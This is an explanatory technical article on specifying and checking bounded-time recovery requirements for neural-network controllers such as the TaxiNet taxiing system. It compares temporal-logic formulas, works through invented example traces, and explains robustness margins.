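# Bounded-time recovery requirements for learned controllers: how they are specified and checked

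## What is a bounded-time recovery requirement, and what kind of system is it set for?

A bounded-time recovery requirement is a rule for a machine that steers itself. When the machine strays from where it should be, it must return to within a stated distance by a stated deadline, and usually it must then stay there for a stated time. Engineers write these rules for aircraft, cars, drones and electronic circuits. The rules are harder to check when a neural network does part of the steering, because nobody wrote by hand how the network turns its inputs into outputs.

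### A taxiing aircraft

TaxiNet is an experimental system that uses a camera to taxi an aircraft along a runway. Boeing developed it for a project of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu et al., 2020) describes how it works. A camera on the right wing faces forward. From each image, a neural network estimates the cross-track error, which is the aircraft's sideways distance from the runway centreline, and the heading error, which is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centreline. A handwritten controller turns these estimates into a steering angle. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 m of the centreline.

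Only the perception part of TaxiNet comes from training. The steering law is ordinary engineering, and in a version that researchers often use for analysis it fits on one line. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) gives it as

steering angle = −0.74 p − 0.44 θ

where p is the cross-track error in metres and θ the heading error in degrees. Take an aircraft 5 m off the line with its nose pointing a further 10° away from it. The law gives −3.7 − 4.4 = −8.1°, a turn back towards the line. If the network mistakes the 5 m for 1 m, the law gives about −5.1° and the aircraft turns back less sharply. The motion is simple as well. Over a short time Δt at speed v, p changes by v Δt sin θ, and θ changes by (v/L) Δt times the tangent of the steering angle, where L is the distance between the front and rear wheels.

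The network is far larger than the steering law that uses its output. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes a taxiing pipeline of the same design that passes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels through roughly 100 layers with more than two million adjustable parameters. For *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020), researchers shrank the images to 8 by 16 pixels and the network to 32 units in three hidden layers, partly so that verification software could handle it. Because the network's last layer and the steering law are both linear, they also merged the two, so that the combined network maps images directly to rudder commands.

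Other networks output the action directly. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) includes a benchmark for verification tools in which a network receives the position and speed of a cart and the angle and angular speed of a pole standing on it, and its output drives the cart. The term *learned controller* covers both arrangements, so a trained model, usually a neural network, may either choose the actions or supply the estimates on which they depend. When something goes wrong with TaxiNet, an engineer can replace the network's estimates with the true position and see whether the steering law alone meets the requirement. This test isn't possible for the cart because it has no control law separate from the network.

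### The loop, the trace and the operating conditions

A wrong estimate changes the steering, which changes where the aircraft is a second later, which changes the next image. The controller, machine and environment form a *closed loop*, in which each affects the next. Recovery is a property of the whole loop, because a network by itself has no position to return to.

Much work on verifying neural networks examines the network in isolation, and some of it includes the taxiing controller. In one benchmark of *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), an image generator and the controller form a single network whose inputs are the aircraft's two state variables and two further numbers for the generator. The task is to determine whether the output stays within a margin of a simple linear model. Showing that it does would be useful because the linear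 model is much easier to analyse, but the task doesn't involve time. Sasaki and colleagues describe their own competition as the closed-loop complement to VNN-COMP.

A recovery requirement constrains a *trace*, the record over time of the quantities it mentions. For TaxiNet, the trace is the cross-track error at each moment of a run, and Fremont and colleagues use 30-second runs. The trace does not include the pixel values or the network's millions of parameters. In *Formal Specification for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2022) defend this abstraction. They specify what a network's outputs stand for, not its internal values, because the possible internal states are astronomically many and have no known direct connection to what the network recognises.

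A requirement also has to state the conditions under which the system must work, called its *operational design domain* (ODD). For an automated parking service, the ODD might be a fixed list of parking lots. Fremont and colleagues describe a nominal operating regime for TaxiNet that serves this purpose. It covers daylight between 6 am and 6 pm, several kinds of cloud and amounts of rain, and starts up to 8 m to either side of the centreline and up to 30° off its direction. Bensalem and colleagues write the ODD into the formula as a condition. If the current operating condition is in the ODD, then the vehicle must not diverge from its reference path by more than a set maximum, such as 0.2 m. Outside the ODD, the vehicle satisfies this formula whatever it does, because an "if … then" statement with a false condition counts as true in logic.

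### Why a distance, a deadline and a holding time

The rule "never leave the tolerance", where the *tolerance* is the distance within which the system counts as being where it should be, suits a system that starts in place and meets no disturbance. But an aircraft that begins a run 8 m from the centreline breaks a 1.5 m rule before the controller has done anything. For such starts, Fremont and colleagues therefore weakened Boeing's requirement so that the aircraft has ten seconds to come within 1.5 m and must then stay there for the rest of the run. Disturbances can cause the same problem later in a run. *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that a neighbouring vehicle crowds out of its lane. Some such departures are unavoidable, and what matters is how soon the car gets back and how long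 it then keeps to the lane.

One could instead keep "never" and widen the tolerance. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) does this for a small version of TaxiNet. The aircraft starts anywhere within 10 m of the centreline and must not go beyond 10 m, the edge of the runway, during a 16-second window. This is useful to check, but an aircraft could meet the requirement while staying 9 m off-centre for the whole run.

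Requiring a system only to "return eventually" is too weak. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* requires that the aircraft not leave the runway and that the controller guide it towards the centre. Without a time limit, no finite trace can refute the second requirement, because an aircraft still 8 m out after a minute may yet come back. Bensalem and colleagues recommend replacing an open-ended "eventually" with a fixed deadline wherever possible, since a violation then occurs at a definite moment that a program can detect.

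An aircraft that weaves from side to side can also meet a deadline, because it comes within the tolerance each time it crosses the centreline. In the TaxiNet experiment in *SAVER* (2024), the aircraft starts 5 m off the centreline with a heading error of 10° and must be within 1 m of it after 100 m of runway. At 5 m/s this takes about 20 seconds, so the distance is in effect a deadline, and an aircraft that cuts across the centreline at the 100 m mark would pass.

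The requirement must therefore state three quantities: the tolerance d, the *recovery deadline* α, which is the longest time allowed between leaving the tolerance and returning to it, and the *holding time* β, which is how long the system must stay within the tolerance after returning. Chen and colleagues call the holding time durability. The values vary widely with the machine. In *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026) test tools on a benchmark in which a neural controller levitates a magnet. The controller has 2 seconds to bring the magnet back near its reference position and must then hold it there for 1 second. The cart and pole start near their balance point, have 8 seconds to settle, and must then stay within a thousandth of a unit of that point until the tenth second.

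Recovery differs from stability, an older notion in control theory. A resting point is stable if a system that starts close enough to it stays close, and asymptotically stable if the system also converges to it as time goes to infinity. Neither definition includes a deadline, so a controller that takes an hour to bring the aircraft back can be asymptotically stable. Recovery also doesn't require convergence, so an aircraft that sways forever within its 1.5 m has recovered. Writers on formal specification also use "stability" for a timed pattern, in which the system must begin a stay of the required length before the deadline. Chen and colleagues distinguish recovery from this pattern too, because they count only the first return, whereas any return before the deadline can satisfy the pattern. Suppose the deadline is 10 seconds and the holding time is 5. An aircraft that returns after 3 seconds,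 leaves a second later and returns for good at 8 seconds satisfies the pattern but not their definition.

### Testing, proof and runtime monitoring

To test a system, engineers run the closed loop from many starting states, usually in a simulator, and check whether each trace meets the requirement. *Falsification* is a directed form of testing that searches for a situation in which the system violates its requirement. In the competition that Khandait and colleagues report, teams submit inputs that they believe cause a violation, and the organisers check each one. A single confirmed violation shows that the system does not always meet the requirement, but no number of passing runs shows what happens from untried starting states.

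A proof covers every starting state in a given set. The tools in the report by Sasaki and colleagues compute a region guaranteed to contain every state the control loop can reach from that set, then check the region against the requirement. Because the computed region is larger than the true one, a tool may return "unknown". One tool did so for a spacecraft docking with another because the computed region grew until it was useless, even though the simulated runs looked stable. Such a proof is also about the equations that model the machine, so it applies to the machine itself only to the extent that those equations are accurate.

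A *runtime monitor* checks a single trace as the system produces it, and reports whether the system is meeting the requirement while there is still time to act. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) studies TaxiNet with a related device, a run-time guard that stops the aircraft after a set number of consecutive failed checks. The word "monitor" can also refer to a program that checks simulated traces, as it does in Maler and Ničković's *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*. They note that monitoring catches faults in the behaviours it checks but does not guarantee that the system is correct.

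### The language of the requirements

All of these checks need an unambiguous rule that a program can evaluate. Such rules can be written in temporal logic, a branch of logic for statements about when things happen. Its classical versions can only express the order of events. *Timed Temporal Logics* (Bouyer, Laroussinie and colleagues, 2017) points out that they cannot express that a repair follows every problem within five minutes. Koymans introduced *metric temporal logic* (MTL) in 1990, which can express such deadlines because it attaches time intervals to the temporal operators. In 2004 Maler and Ničković created *signal temporal logic* (STL) by adding comparisons on real-valued quantities such as voltages or distances.

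Recovery requirements mainly use three operators. In the examples, e is the size of the cross-track error in metres, v is the speed, and times are in seconds.

| Operator | Reading | Example |
|---|---|---|
| always, G[a,b] φ | φ is true at every moment from a to b from now | G[0,30] (e ≤ 1.5): the aircraft stays within 1.5 m for the next 30 s |
| eventually, F[a,b] φ | φ is true at one moment or more between a and b from now | F[0,10] (e ≤ 1.5): at some moment in the next 10 s the aircraft is within 1.5 m |
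| until, φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂ | φ₂ is true at some moment between a and b from now, and φ₁ is true at every moment before that | (brake on) U[0,5] (v = 0): the brake stays on until the aircraft stands still, at most 5 s from now |

Some authors, Fremont and colleagues among them, write a square □ for "always" and a diamond ◇ for "eventually".

The full grammar of STL is short. In the version that Chen and colleagues use, it reads

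φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | φ₁ U_I φ₂

A formula is a basic comparison p, the negation of a formula, two formulas joined by "and", or two formulas joined by "until" with a time interval I. A basic comparison has the form μ(ξ(t)) ≥ c, where ξ(t) is the trace's values at time t, μ is a function that computes a number from them, and c is a constant. The 1.5 m tolerance can be written in this form as −e(t) ≥ −1.5.

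Whether a trace ξ satisfies a formula at time t follows from four rules:

- A comparison p is true at t if the inequality is true of the values at t.
- ¬φ is true at t if φ is not.
- φ₁ ∧ φ₂ is true at t if both parts are.
- φ₁ U_I φ₂ is true at t if there is a time t′ in the interval I, counted from t, at which φ₂ is true, and φ₁ is true at every time from t up to but not including t′.

"Eventually" and "always" are defined using "until". F_I φ ("eventually") abbreviates "true until φ", which only requires φ to hold at some moment in the interval I. G_I φ ("always") abbreviates ¬F_I ¬φ, which means φ never fails in the interval. For example, suppose a trace has e = 2.0, 1.2 and 1.8 at 0, 1 and 2 seconds. At time 0, F[0,2] (e ≤ 1.5) is true because e is 1.2 at 1 second, and G[0,2] (e ≤ 1.5) is false because e is 2.0 at 0 seconds. Besides this true/false semantics, STL has a numerical one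 called *robustness*, which measures by how much a trace meets or misses a formula.

Definitions differ on whether φ₁ must be true at the starting moment t. In Maler and Ničković's version, it need not be. Whether a formula is true can also depend on whether one evaluates it at every instant or only at separate moments of observation. Bouyer and colleagues give a run on which the same formula is true under one reading and false under the other.

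Operators can be nested, and the inner operator's interval is then counted from the time picked by the outer one. Maler and Ničković give an example from circuit design in which, after a trigger, a signal x must fall below 1 in absolute value within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300. The part after the trigger is written F[0,600] G[0,300] (|x| < 1). The 300 units start when the signal settles, which may be as late as unit 600, so deciding whether the formula holds can require a trace that runs 900 units past the trigger. If the signal settles at 500 and the recording stops at 700, the trace ends 100 units before the holding period does.

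## How is a return within a set distance and time written as a formula?

Let e be the size of the cross-track error in metres, and let φ stand for e ≤ d, "the aircraft is within the tolerance". Engineers can combine φ with "always" (□), "eventually" (◇) and "until" (U) in several ways that all sound like a demand to return in time. Five of them are:

| | Formula | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| (1) | □φ | The aircraft is within the tolerance for the whole run. |
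| (2) | ◇[0,α] □φ | By the deadline, the aircraft is within the tolerance for good. |
| (3) | □(¬φ → ◇[0,α] φ) | Whenever the aircraft is outside, it is inside at some moment in the next α seconds. |
| (4) | ◇[0,α] □[0,β) φ | By the deadline, the aircraft begins a stay inside that lasts at least β seconds. |
| (5) | ¬φ U[0,α] □[0,β) φ | The aircraft's first return comes by the deadline and lasts at least β seconds. |

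An "always" without an interval runs to the end of the recording. The round bracket in [0,β) excludes the end point, so with one sample per second and β = 4, the interval covers four samples.

### Five verdicts on one run

In this invented example, the run is sampled once per second, the tolerance d is 1.5 m, the recovery deadline α is 6 seconds and the holding time β is 4 seconds. Bold values lie outside the tolerance.

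| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e (m) | **4.0** | **3.0** | **2.0** | 1.2 | 1.0 | **1.7** | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | **1.8** | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The aircraft starts 4 m off the centreline and comes within the tolerance at second 3. It leaves for one sample at second 5, stays inside from second 6 to second 11, leaves again at second 12 and returns at second 13. At time 0, the third and fourth formulas are true and the other three are false.

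Formula (1) is false because the error at second 0 is 4.0 m. It would still be false with a smaller initial error, because the rule is also broken at seconds 5 and 12.

Formula (2) requires the aircraft to stay within the tolerance from some moment between seconds 0 and 6 onward. The aircraft is outside the tolerance at second 12, so the formula is false.

Formula (3) is true. The aircraft is outside at seconds 0, 1, 2, 5 and 12, and its longest return takes three seconds, from second 0 to second 3.

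Formula (4) is true because the stay that begins at second 6, the latest start the deadline allows, has samples inside at seconds 6, 7, 8 and 9. The stay that begins at second 3 does not satisfy the formula because it ends after two samples.

Formula (5) is false. Its "until" requires the aircraft to be outside at every sample before the lasting stay begins. The return at second 3 comes first but doesn't last four seconds. The stay that begins at second 6 doesn't qualify because the aircraft was already inside at second 3.

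Formulas (4) and (5) don't depend on anything after second 9, because the holding time after the latest permitted return ends then. The excursion at second 12 therefore doesn't affect either verdict, whether it is 1.8 m or 18 m.

Formula (3) covers the whole run, but it only limits how long the aircraft can stay outside at a stretch. The condition "whenever the aircraft is outside" adds nothing, because an aircraft that is inside at a given moment already satisfies ◇[0,α] φ at that moment. Formula (3) is therefore equivalent to □◇[0,α] φ. With a deadline of 6 seconds, an aircraft could be outside at six of every seven samples and still comply. Chen and colleagues reject this pattern as a definition of resilience because it doesn't require the system to stay inside for any length of time.

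### TaxiNet's formula allows one grace period

The words "within α seconds, and then always" in formula (2) suggest a rule about returning. In fact, the formula is equivalent to a simpler one:

◇[0,α] □φ is equivalent to □[α,∞) φ

The right-hand side means "always φ from time α on". To see why this is equivalent to (2), suppose first that (2) is true. Then φ is true from some moment t′ onward, and t′ is no later than α, so φ is true at every moment from α on. Conversely, if φ is true at every moment from α on, then (2) is true with t′ = α. The equivalence holds for any recording that reaches time α.

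Fremont and colleagues used formulas (1) and (2) for TaxiNet. Boeing's original requirement is □(CTE ≤ 1.5), where CTE is the cross-track error in metres. The weakened requirement, for runs that start off-centre, is ◇[0,10] □(CTE ≤ 1.5). In a 30-second run, this is equivalent to □[10,30] (CTE ≤ 1.5), so the aircraft may do anything for the first ten seconds but must stay within tolerance for the remaining twenty. If it drifts to 1.6 m for a tenth of a second at second 25, the run fails.

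This suits the experiment, in which the researchers chose the starting position and wanted to know whether the aircraft could recover from it. They picked starting ranges from which the aircraft could always reach the centreline within the ten seconds. The formula suits a longer taxi less well, because a gust or a misleading shadow may push the aircraft out of the tolerance at any time, and the formula allows no second grace period. Adding another "always" in front doesn't help, because at a later time t, formula (2) requires φ from t + α on, which the formula at time 0 already required.

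### The first return or any lasting return

Formula (4) is a common way to write recovery with a holding time. *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement* (2026) uses it as a standard example of nested operators.

Chen and colleagues chose formula (5), which considers only the first return, because they wanted to give each run two numbers, one for how early the system recovers and one for how long the recovery lasts. With formula (4), it isn't clear which return to measure. In the run above, for example, the aircraft returns after 3 seconds and stays for 2, then returns at second 6 and stays for 6.

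A lane-keeping example in *An STL-based Approach to Resilient Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Chen, Paoletti and colleagues, 2022) also gives a practical argument for formula (5). Outside forces push a car out of its lane. An aggressive controller steers it back quickly but overshoots, so the car soon leaves the lane again. A cautious controller takes longer, but the car then stays in the lane. The overshoot is a failed recovery under formula (5), but not under formula (4) as long as the car settles before the deadline.

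Formula (5) is stricter than (4). Any run that satisfies (5) also satisfies (4), because the lasting first return is one of the returns that (4) accepts. But larger errors can change (5) from false to true. Suppose the errors at seconds 3 and 4 of the example had both been 1.6 m instead of 1.2 m and 1.0 m. The aircraft would then have stayed outside until second 6, and its first return would have lasted. Formula (5) would be true, even though the aircraft was further from the centreline at two samples and closer at none. This can happen because (5) requires the aircraft to satisfy ¬φ before it returns.

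So the choice between (4) and (5) depends on whether a short-lived return does any harm. If the aircraft only has to have settled by the deadline, (4) fits better. If something else relies on the first return, such as a pilot who stops watching once the aircraft is back on the line, a return that doesn't last is a failure and (5) is the right formula.

Two later papers by other authors use formula (5). *An STREL-based Formulation of Spatial Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) adapts it from time to space by replacing the two time limits with two distances. *Resilient-Native and Intelligent Next-Generation Wireless Systems* (2025) applies it to communication networks, but writes the holding interval as [0,β] instead of [0,β).

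Whether the holding interval includes its endpoint can change the verdict. In the example, the stay that begins at second 6 covers six samples, from 6 to 11. If the holding time were 6 seconds, [0,6) would cover exactly those samples and the stay would be long enough. The closed interval [0,6] would also include second 12, when the aircraft is outside, so the stay would be too short. Chen and colleagues prefer the open end because they treat each sample as valid until the next one. On that reading, the value at second 11 holds until second 12, so the aircraft was inside for a full six seconds. At one sample per second, the closed interval adds a whole second to the requirement, but at 100 samples per second the difference would rarely matter.

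### Requiring recovery after every excursion

Formula (5) at time 0 examines one recovery. An aircraft that taxis for several minutes needs a rule for every excursion, and the obvious step is to put "always" in front:

□(¬φ U[0,α] □[0,β) φ)

Chen and colleagues describe this combination as enforcing the recovery requirement for each recovery episode in the period that the "always" covers, but the "always" also applies the formula at moments when the aircraft is already inside the tolerance. If φ is true now, "¬φ until the lasting stay" can hold only if the lasting stay starts now, so the aircraft must remain inside for the next β seconds, however long it has already been there.

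In the example, the aircraft is inside from second 6 through second 11. The formula still fails at second 9, because it covers the samples at seconds 9, 10, 11 and 12, and the aircraft is outside at second 12. It fails at seconds 10 and 11 for the same reason. The stay lasts six seconds, longer than the required four, but fewer than four seconds of it remain at each of these points.

Chen and colleagues give an example that contains such a case. They evaluate the property x > 0 with a deadline of 1 step and a holding time of 2 steps, for all starting times from 0 to 20. Each result is a pair of numbers, the time to spare before the deadline and the time held beyond the holding time. One of the worst results they report is (1, −1) at time 5, which means that the property is already true at time 5 but will remain true for only one step, one short of the required two. Their result for time 0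 is (−1, 2), so the signal recovered at time 2 and held until it failed at time 6. Although this stay lasted four steps, twice the required length, the result at time 5, its last step, still shows a shortfall.

Such failures occur before every new excursion if the holding time is longer than one sample. Suppose "always (5)" is true and the aircraft is inside at some sample. The formula then requires it to be inside at the next sample as well. The same reasoning applies at each later sample until the end of the run, so the aircraft can never leave once it has come in. The combined formula permits one excursion at the start and none later, which is even stricter than TaxiNet's formula (2), which allows the aircraft to go in and out during the grace period.

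Moving the "always" inside formula (5), so that □φ replaces φ, doesn't help either. Once □φ is true it remains true, so the holding time has no effect and the formula is equivalent to formula (2), which only requires □φ to become true by the deadline.

The remedy is to apply formula (5) only at the moment an excursion begins. Let ◯ mean "at the next sample". An excursion begins when the aircraft is inside at one sample and outside at the next, so the rule becomes

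(6) □((φ ∧ ◯¬φ) → ◯(¬φ U[0,α] □[0,β) φ))

Formula (6) doesn't apply to the first recovery of an aircraft that begins outside the tolerance, because that recovery doesn't follow a crossing from inside to outside. A second clause covers this case by requiring formula (5) to be true at time 0 if φ is false at time 0.

In the example, the start clause applies at second 0 and fails because the first return lasts only two seconds. Formula (6) applies to the excursions at seconds 5 and 12. After the excursion at second 5, the aircraft returns at second 6 and stays inside long enough. After the one at second 12, it returns at second 13 and is still inside at second 15, when the recording ends one sample short of the required four. Without the start clause, the check would miss the only recovery that clearly failed.

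There is a shorter way to write the two clauses together:

□(¬φ → (¬φ U[0,α] □[0,β) φ))

This short version applies at every moment outside the tolerance, not only at the first moment of an excursion. The extra moments don't change the requirement, because if the aircraft returns within α of the start of an excursion, that return is also within α of any later moment in the excursion. The short version also works in continuous time, where there is no "next sample".

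The levitating-magnet benchmark in the competition run by Khandait and colleagues has nearly this form. The magnet's reference position Ref ranges from 1 to 3. The tolerance is 0.005 + 0.03 |Ref|, so it grows from 0.035 to 0.095 with the reference. If φ now means that the magnet is within this tolerance, the requirement reads

□[1,37] (¬φ → ◇[0,2] □[0,1] φ)

The part after the arrow is formula (4), so the magnet may briefly enter the tolerance and swing out again, as long as it settles within 2 seconds. The outer "always" stops at second 37 of the 40-second run so that even the latest excursion it covers has time for a 2-second recovery and a 1-second hold before the recording ends.

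Ignoring the end of the recording can distort a result. Chen and colleagues simulated a delivery drone for 130 seconds, and it never exceeded its height limit of 120 m. For the requirement that it always recover within 4 seconds and then stay within the limit for 4 seconds, the worst case they report is at second 130, where the holding time falls short by the full 4 seconds only because the recording ends there.

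A requirement can also start from the cause of a deviation instead of the deviation itself. In another benchmark from the same competition, an engine's fuel controller has 1 second to adjust after each sudden jump or drop of the throttle, and must then keep the deviation in the air-fuel ratio below 0.008 until 5 seconds after the change. This approach is practical when engineers know which disturbances matter and can detect them. For TaxiNet, the causes include shadows and worn markings, and detecting that the aircraft has left the tolerance is much easier than listing everything that might push it out.

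Even a rule that covers every excursion doesn't limit how many there are. With a deadline α of 6 seconds and a holding time β of 4 seconds, an aircraft could repeatedly spend 6 seconds outside and 4 inside, and still satisfy the requirement while being outside for 60% of the run. In general, the share of time outside can be as high as α/(α + β), so a longer holding time lowers this maximum. To limit excursions further, engineers need a separate rule on their number or total length.

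### How far out, and on which side

None of the recovery formulas limits how far the aircraft can stray before it returns. If the error at second 1 of the example were 12 m instead of 3 m, none of the five verdicts would change, although an aircraft 12 m from the centreline may be off the runway. TaxiNet's formula (2) has the same gap, since it places no condition on the first ten seconds. Fremont and colleagues counted runway departures separately and found them in 9.1% of the runs with the original network.

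A hard outer limit D closes the gap. The full requirement is then

□(e ≤ D) ∧ □(¬φ → (¬φ U[0,α] □[0,β) φ))

The first part must hold at every moment, from the start. For TaxiNet, D must be at least 8 m, because otherwise some permitted starting positions would already violate the limit. D must also be small enough to keep the aircraft on the runway. In the small version of TaxiNet, whose runway edge lies 10 m from the centreline, D must therefore be between 8 and 10 m. If the limit refers to the aircraft's centre, it should also allow for the width of the landing gear.

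A hard limit can vary by location. Bensalem and colleagues' formulas for automated parking set one maximum deviation from the middle of the lane for straight stretches and another for curves. A formula for a runway could likewise set a separate limit for a narrow section.

The formula also depends on whether e is a distance or a signed offset. In the example, e is the size of the error, which is never negative. Fremont and colleagues define CTE as the aircraft's left-right offset and write CTE ≤ 1.5 in their formulas, without absolute-value bars. If offsets to the left are negative, an aircraft 8 m to the left has a CTE of −8 and satisfies CTE ≤ 1.5. Their description, "within 1.5 m", shows that they mean the distance, but anyone copying the formula into a program has to write |CTE| ≤ 1.5.

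The mistake is easy to miss because it hides overshoots. Suppose the aircraft in the example approaches from the right, crosses the centreline and is 1.7 m to the left at second 5, so its signed offset is −1.7. This is an excursion when the formula uses the absolute value, and formula (5) is false. If the signed offset is used instead, −1.7 counts as inside, so the first return appears to last from second 3 to second 11 and formula (5) becomes true.

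One can also replace the absolute value with two comparisons, p ≤ d and p ≥ −d, where p is the signed offset. They must be joined inside the temporal operators. Suppose someone instead writes formula (4) once for each side and joins the two copies with "and". An aircraft that spends four seconds 3 m to the right and then four seconds 3 m to the left satisfies both copies without being within the tolerance at any sample. Each copy limits the offset on only one side, so the aircraft satisfies it while on the other side.

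### A driving rule that starts when a gap becomes unsafe

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules that Intel's subsidiary Mobileye developed for automated cars. Hekmatnejad, Yaghoubi and colleagues (2019), in *Encoding and Monitoring Responsibility Sensitive Safety Rules for Automated Vehicles*, translated part of it into STL. They describe RSS as an attempt to formalise the legal idea of a duty of care, so that after an accident one can tell which vehicle broke the rules. According to *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), each rule pairs a condition that a car can check instantly, such as a safe distance, with a "proper response", a way of driving that keeps the car safe if it begins while the condition is still true.

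For one car following another in the same lane, the safe distance is how far the rear car travels before it stops, minus how far the front car travels. The calculation takes a pessimistic view. The rear car accelerates as hard as permitted during its response time ρ and then brakes only as hard as required, while the front car brakes as hard as permitted:

d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2c)

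or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, a is the maximum permitted acceleration, b the minimum required braking and c the maximum permitted braking. In their case study, Hekmatnejad and colleagues use a response time of 0.5 seconds and values of 5.5, 4 and 10 m/s² for a, b and c. If both cars travel at 20 m/s, the safe distance comes to about 55 m.

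Let S mean that the gap is larger than the safe distance. The rule for the rear car has the same trigger as formula (6):

□((S ∧ ◯¬S) → ◯P)

P is the proper response. Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and Fainekos (2020), in *Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules*, describe its two stages. During the response time, the car must not accelerate by more than the permitted maximum. After that, it must brake at least as hard as the rule requires. Both duties end as soon as the gap is safe again. In STL, P reads

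P = (S R[0,ρ) A) ∧ (S R[ρ,∞) B)

where A means that the rear car keeps to the acceleration limit and B that it brakes hard enough. The operator R, "release", means that the second formula must be true throughout the interval unless the first has already become true. So "S R[ρ,∞) B" requires braking from time ρ on, until the gap is safe. The 2019 version also includes in P the assumption that the front car brakes no harder than the permitted maximum, whereas the 2020 version constrains only the car under test.

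Hekmatnejad and colleagues had to fix the same problem that formula (6) has at the start of a recording. If two cars are already too close when the recording begins, their distance never changes from safe to unsafe, so the researchers added a clause for that case. They also had to decide when the duty to respond ends in traffic with several lanes. Cars are in danger only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways. Another car may create the danger by cutting in and remove it by pulling ahead, so the revised formula ends the duty when either distance becomes safe, whichever one caused the danger.

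The response time in RSS limits how long the rear car may take to start braking, but RSS does not limit how long the gap may stay unsafe, as a recovery requirement would. If the front car keeps slowing down, the rear car can do everything the rule requires and still not restore the gap until both have stopped. The gap depends on both drivers, so judging one of them by its size would make that driver answerable for the other's behaviour. It makes sense to judge TaxiNet by whether the aircraft returns to the centreline in time, because that depends mostly on the aircraft's own steering.

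Simulated tests by Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and Fainekos show how much this changes the verdicts. Fainekos (2023) reported in a later talk, *Testing "it" in an open world assumption*, that 60% of 1,000 test scenarios violated a plain "never collide" formula, but only 23% violated the RSS rules. The surrounding cars manoeuvred at random, so in many of the collisions the car under test had followed the rules. In 19 scenarios, the car broke the rules without causing an accident.

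## How is the quality of a recovery measured?

A true-or-false verdict doesn't distinguish an aircraft that returns a tenth of a second late from one that never returns. It also doesn't show how close a successful run came to failing. Fainekos and Pappas (2009) illustrate the second problem in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* with the requirement that whenever a signal drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within 2 time units. They plot two signals that satisfy this requirement, but one barely does, and adding random noise makes it fail.

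### A margin in metres

Robustness replaces the verdict with a number. The number is positive if the trace satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it, and its size indicates how far the trace is from the opposite verdict. Fainekos and Pappas define this as the distance to the nearest trace with the opposite verdict, where the distance between two traces is the largest gap between them at any moment. They also show how to build up a cautious estimate of this distance from the parts of the formula. Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, give the rules for STL:

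- The robustness of a comparison is the amount by which the inequality is met or missed. For φ, "e ≤ 1.5", it is 1.5 − e.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the minimum of its parts, and "or" takes the maximum.
- "Always" takes the minimum over its interval, and "eventually" takes the maximum.
- "φ₁ until φ₂" gives each moment t′ in the interval a score, which is the smaller of φ₂'s robustness at t′ and the lowest robustness of φ₁ before t′. The result is the highest of these scores.

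For the example run from the previous section, with its deadline of 6 seconds and holding time of 4, the margins 1.5 − e are:

| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin (m) | −2.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

Formula (2), "by the deadline, inside for good", has a robustness of −0.3 m because the aircraft is 0.3 m outside at second 12, which is included in the rest of the run for any start between seconds 0 and 6.

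Formula (4), "by the deadline, the start of a stay of at least four seconds", has a robustness of 0.5 m. The stay that begins at second 6 has a margin of at least 0.5 m in each of its first four samples, and any four-sample period that starts earlier includes a sample outside the tolerance.

Formula (5), which considers only the first return, has a robustness of −0.2 m, given by the return at second 3. The aircraft is outside the tolerance at every earlier sample, as the formula requires, but the next four samples include the overshoot at second 5, when it is 0.2 m too far out. The return at second 6 scores only −0.5 m because the aircraft is 0.5 m inside the tolerance at second 4, when the formula requires it to be outside.

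Any trace that differs from this one by less than 0.5 m at every sample is guaranteed to satisfy formula (4) too. So if the position sensor is accurate to within 0.4 m, sensor error can't have caused the verdict on formula (4). The same error could have caused the verdict on formula (5), because the true overshoot may have stayed within the tolerance.

The estimate can be smaller than the true distance. For example, "φ or not φ" is true of every trace, so no disturbance could make it false, but under the rules its robustness at second 3 is only 0.3 m, the larger of 0.3 and −0.3. An underestimate is safe because it never overstates how much disturbance the trace can tolerate.

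A more serious limitation for recovery is that robustness is measured in metres, even when the failure is one of timing. In a second run, the aircraft approaches the centreline slowly, with errors of 4.0, 3.5, 3.0, 2.6, 2.3, 2.0 and 1.7 m from second 0 to second 6. It comes within the limit at second 7, one second late, and stays there for six seconds. Its robustness for formula (5) is −0.2 m, because it was 0.2 m outside the limit at the deadline. The first run, which returned early and overshot, has the same robustness. So does a third run that starts like the second run and then stays 1.7 m from the centreline until the recording ends.

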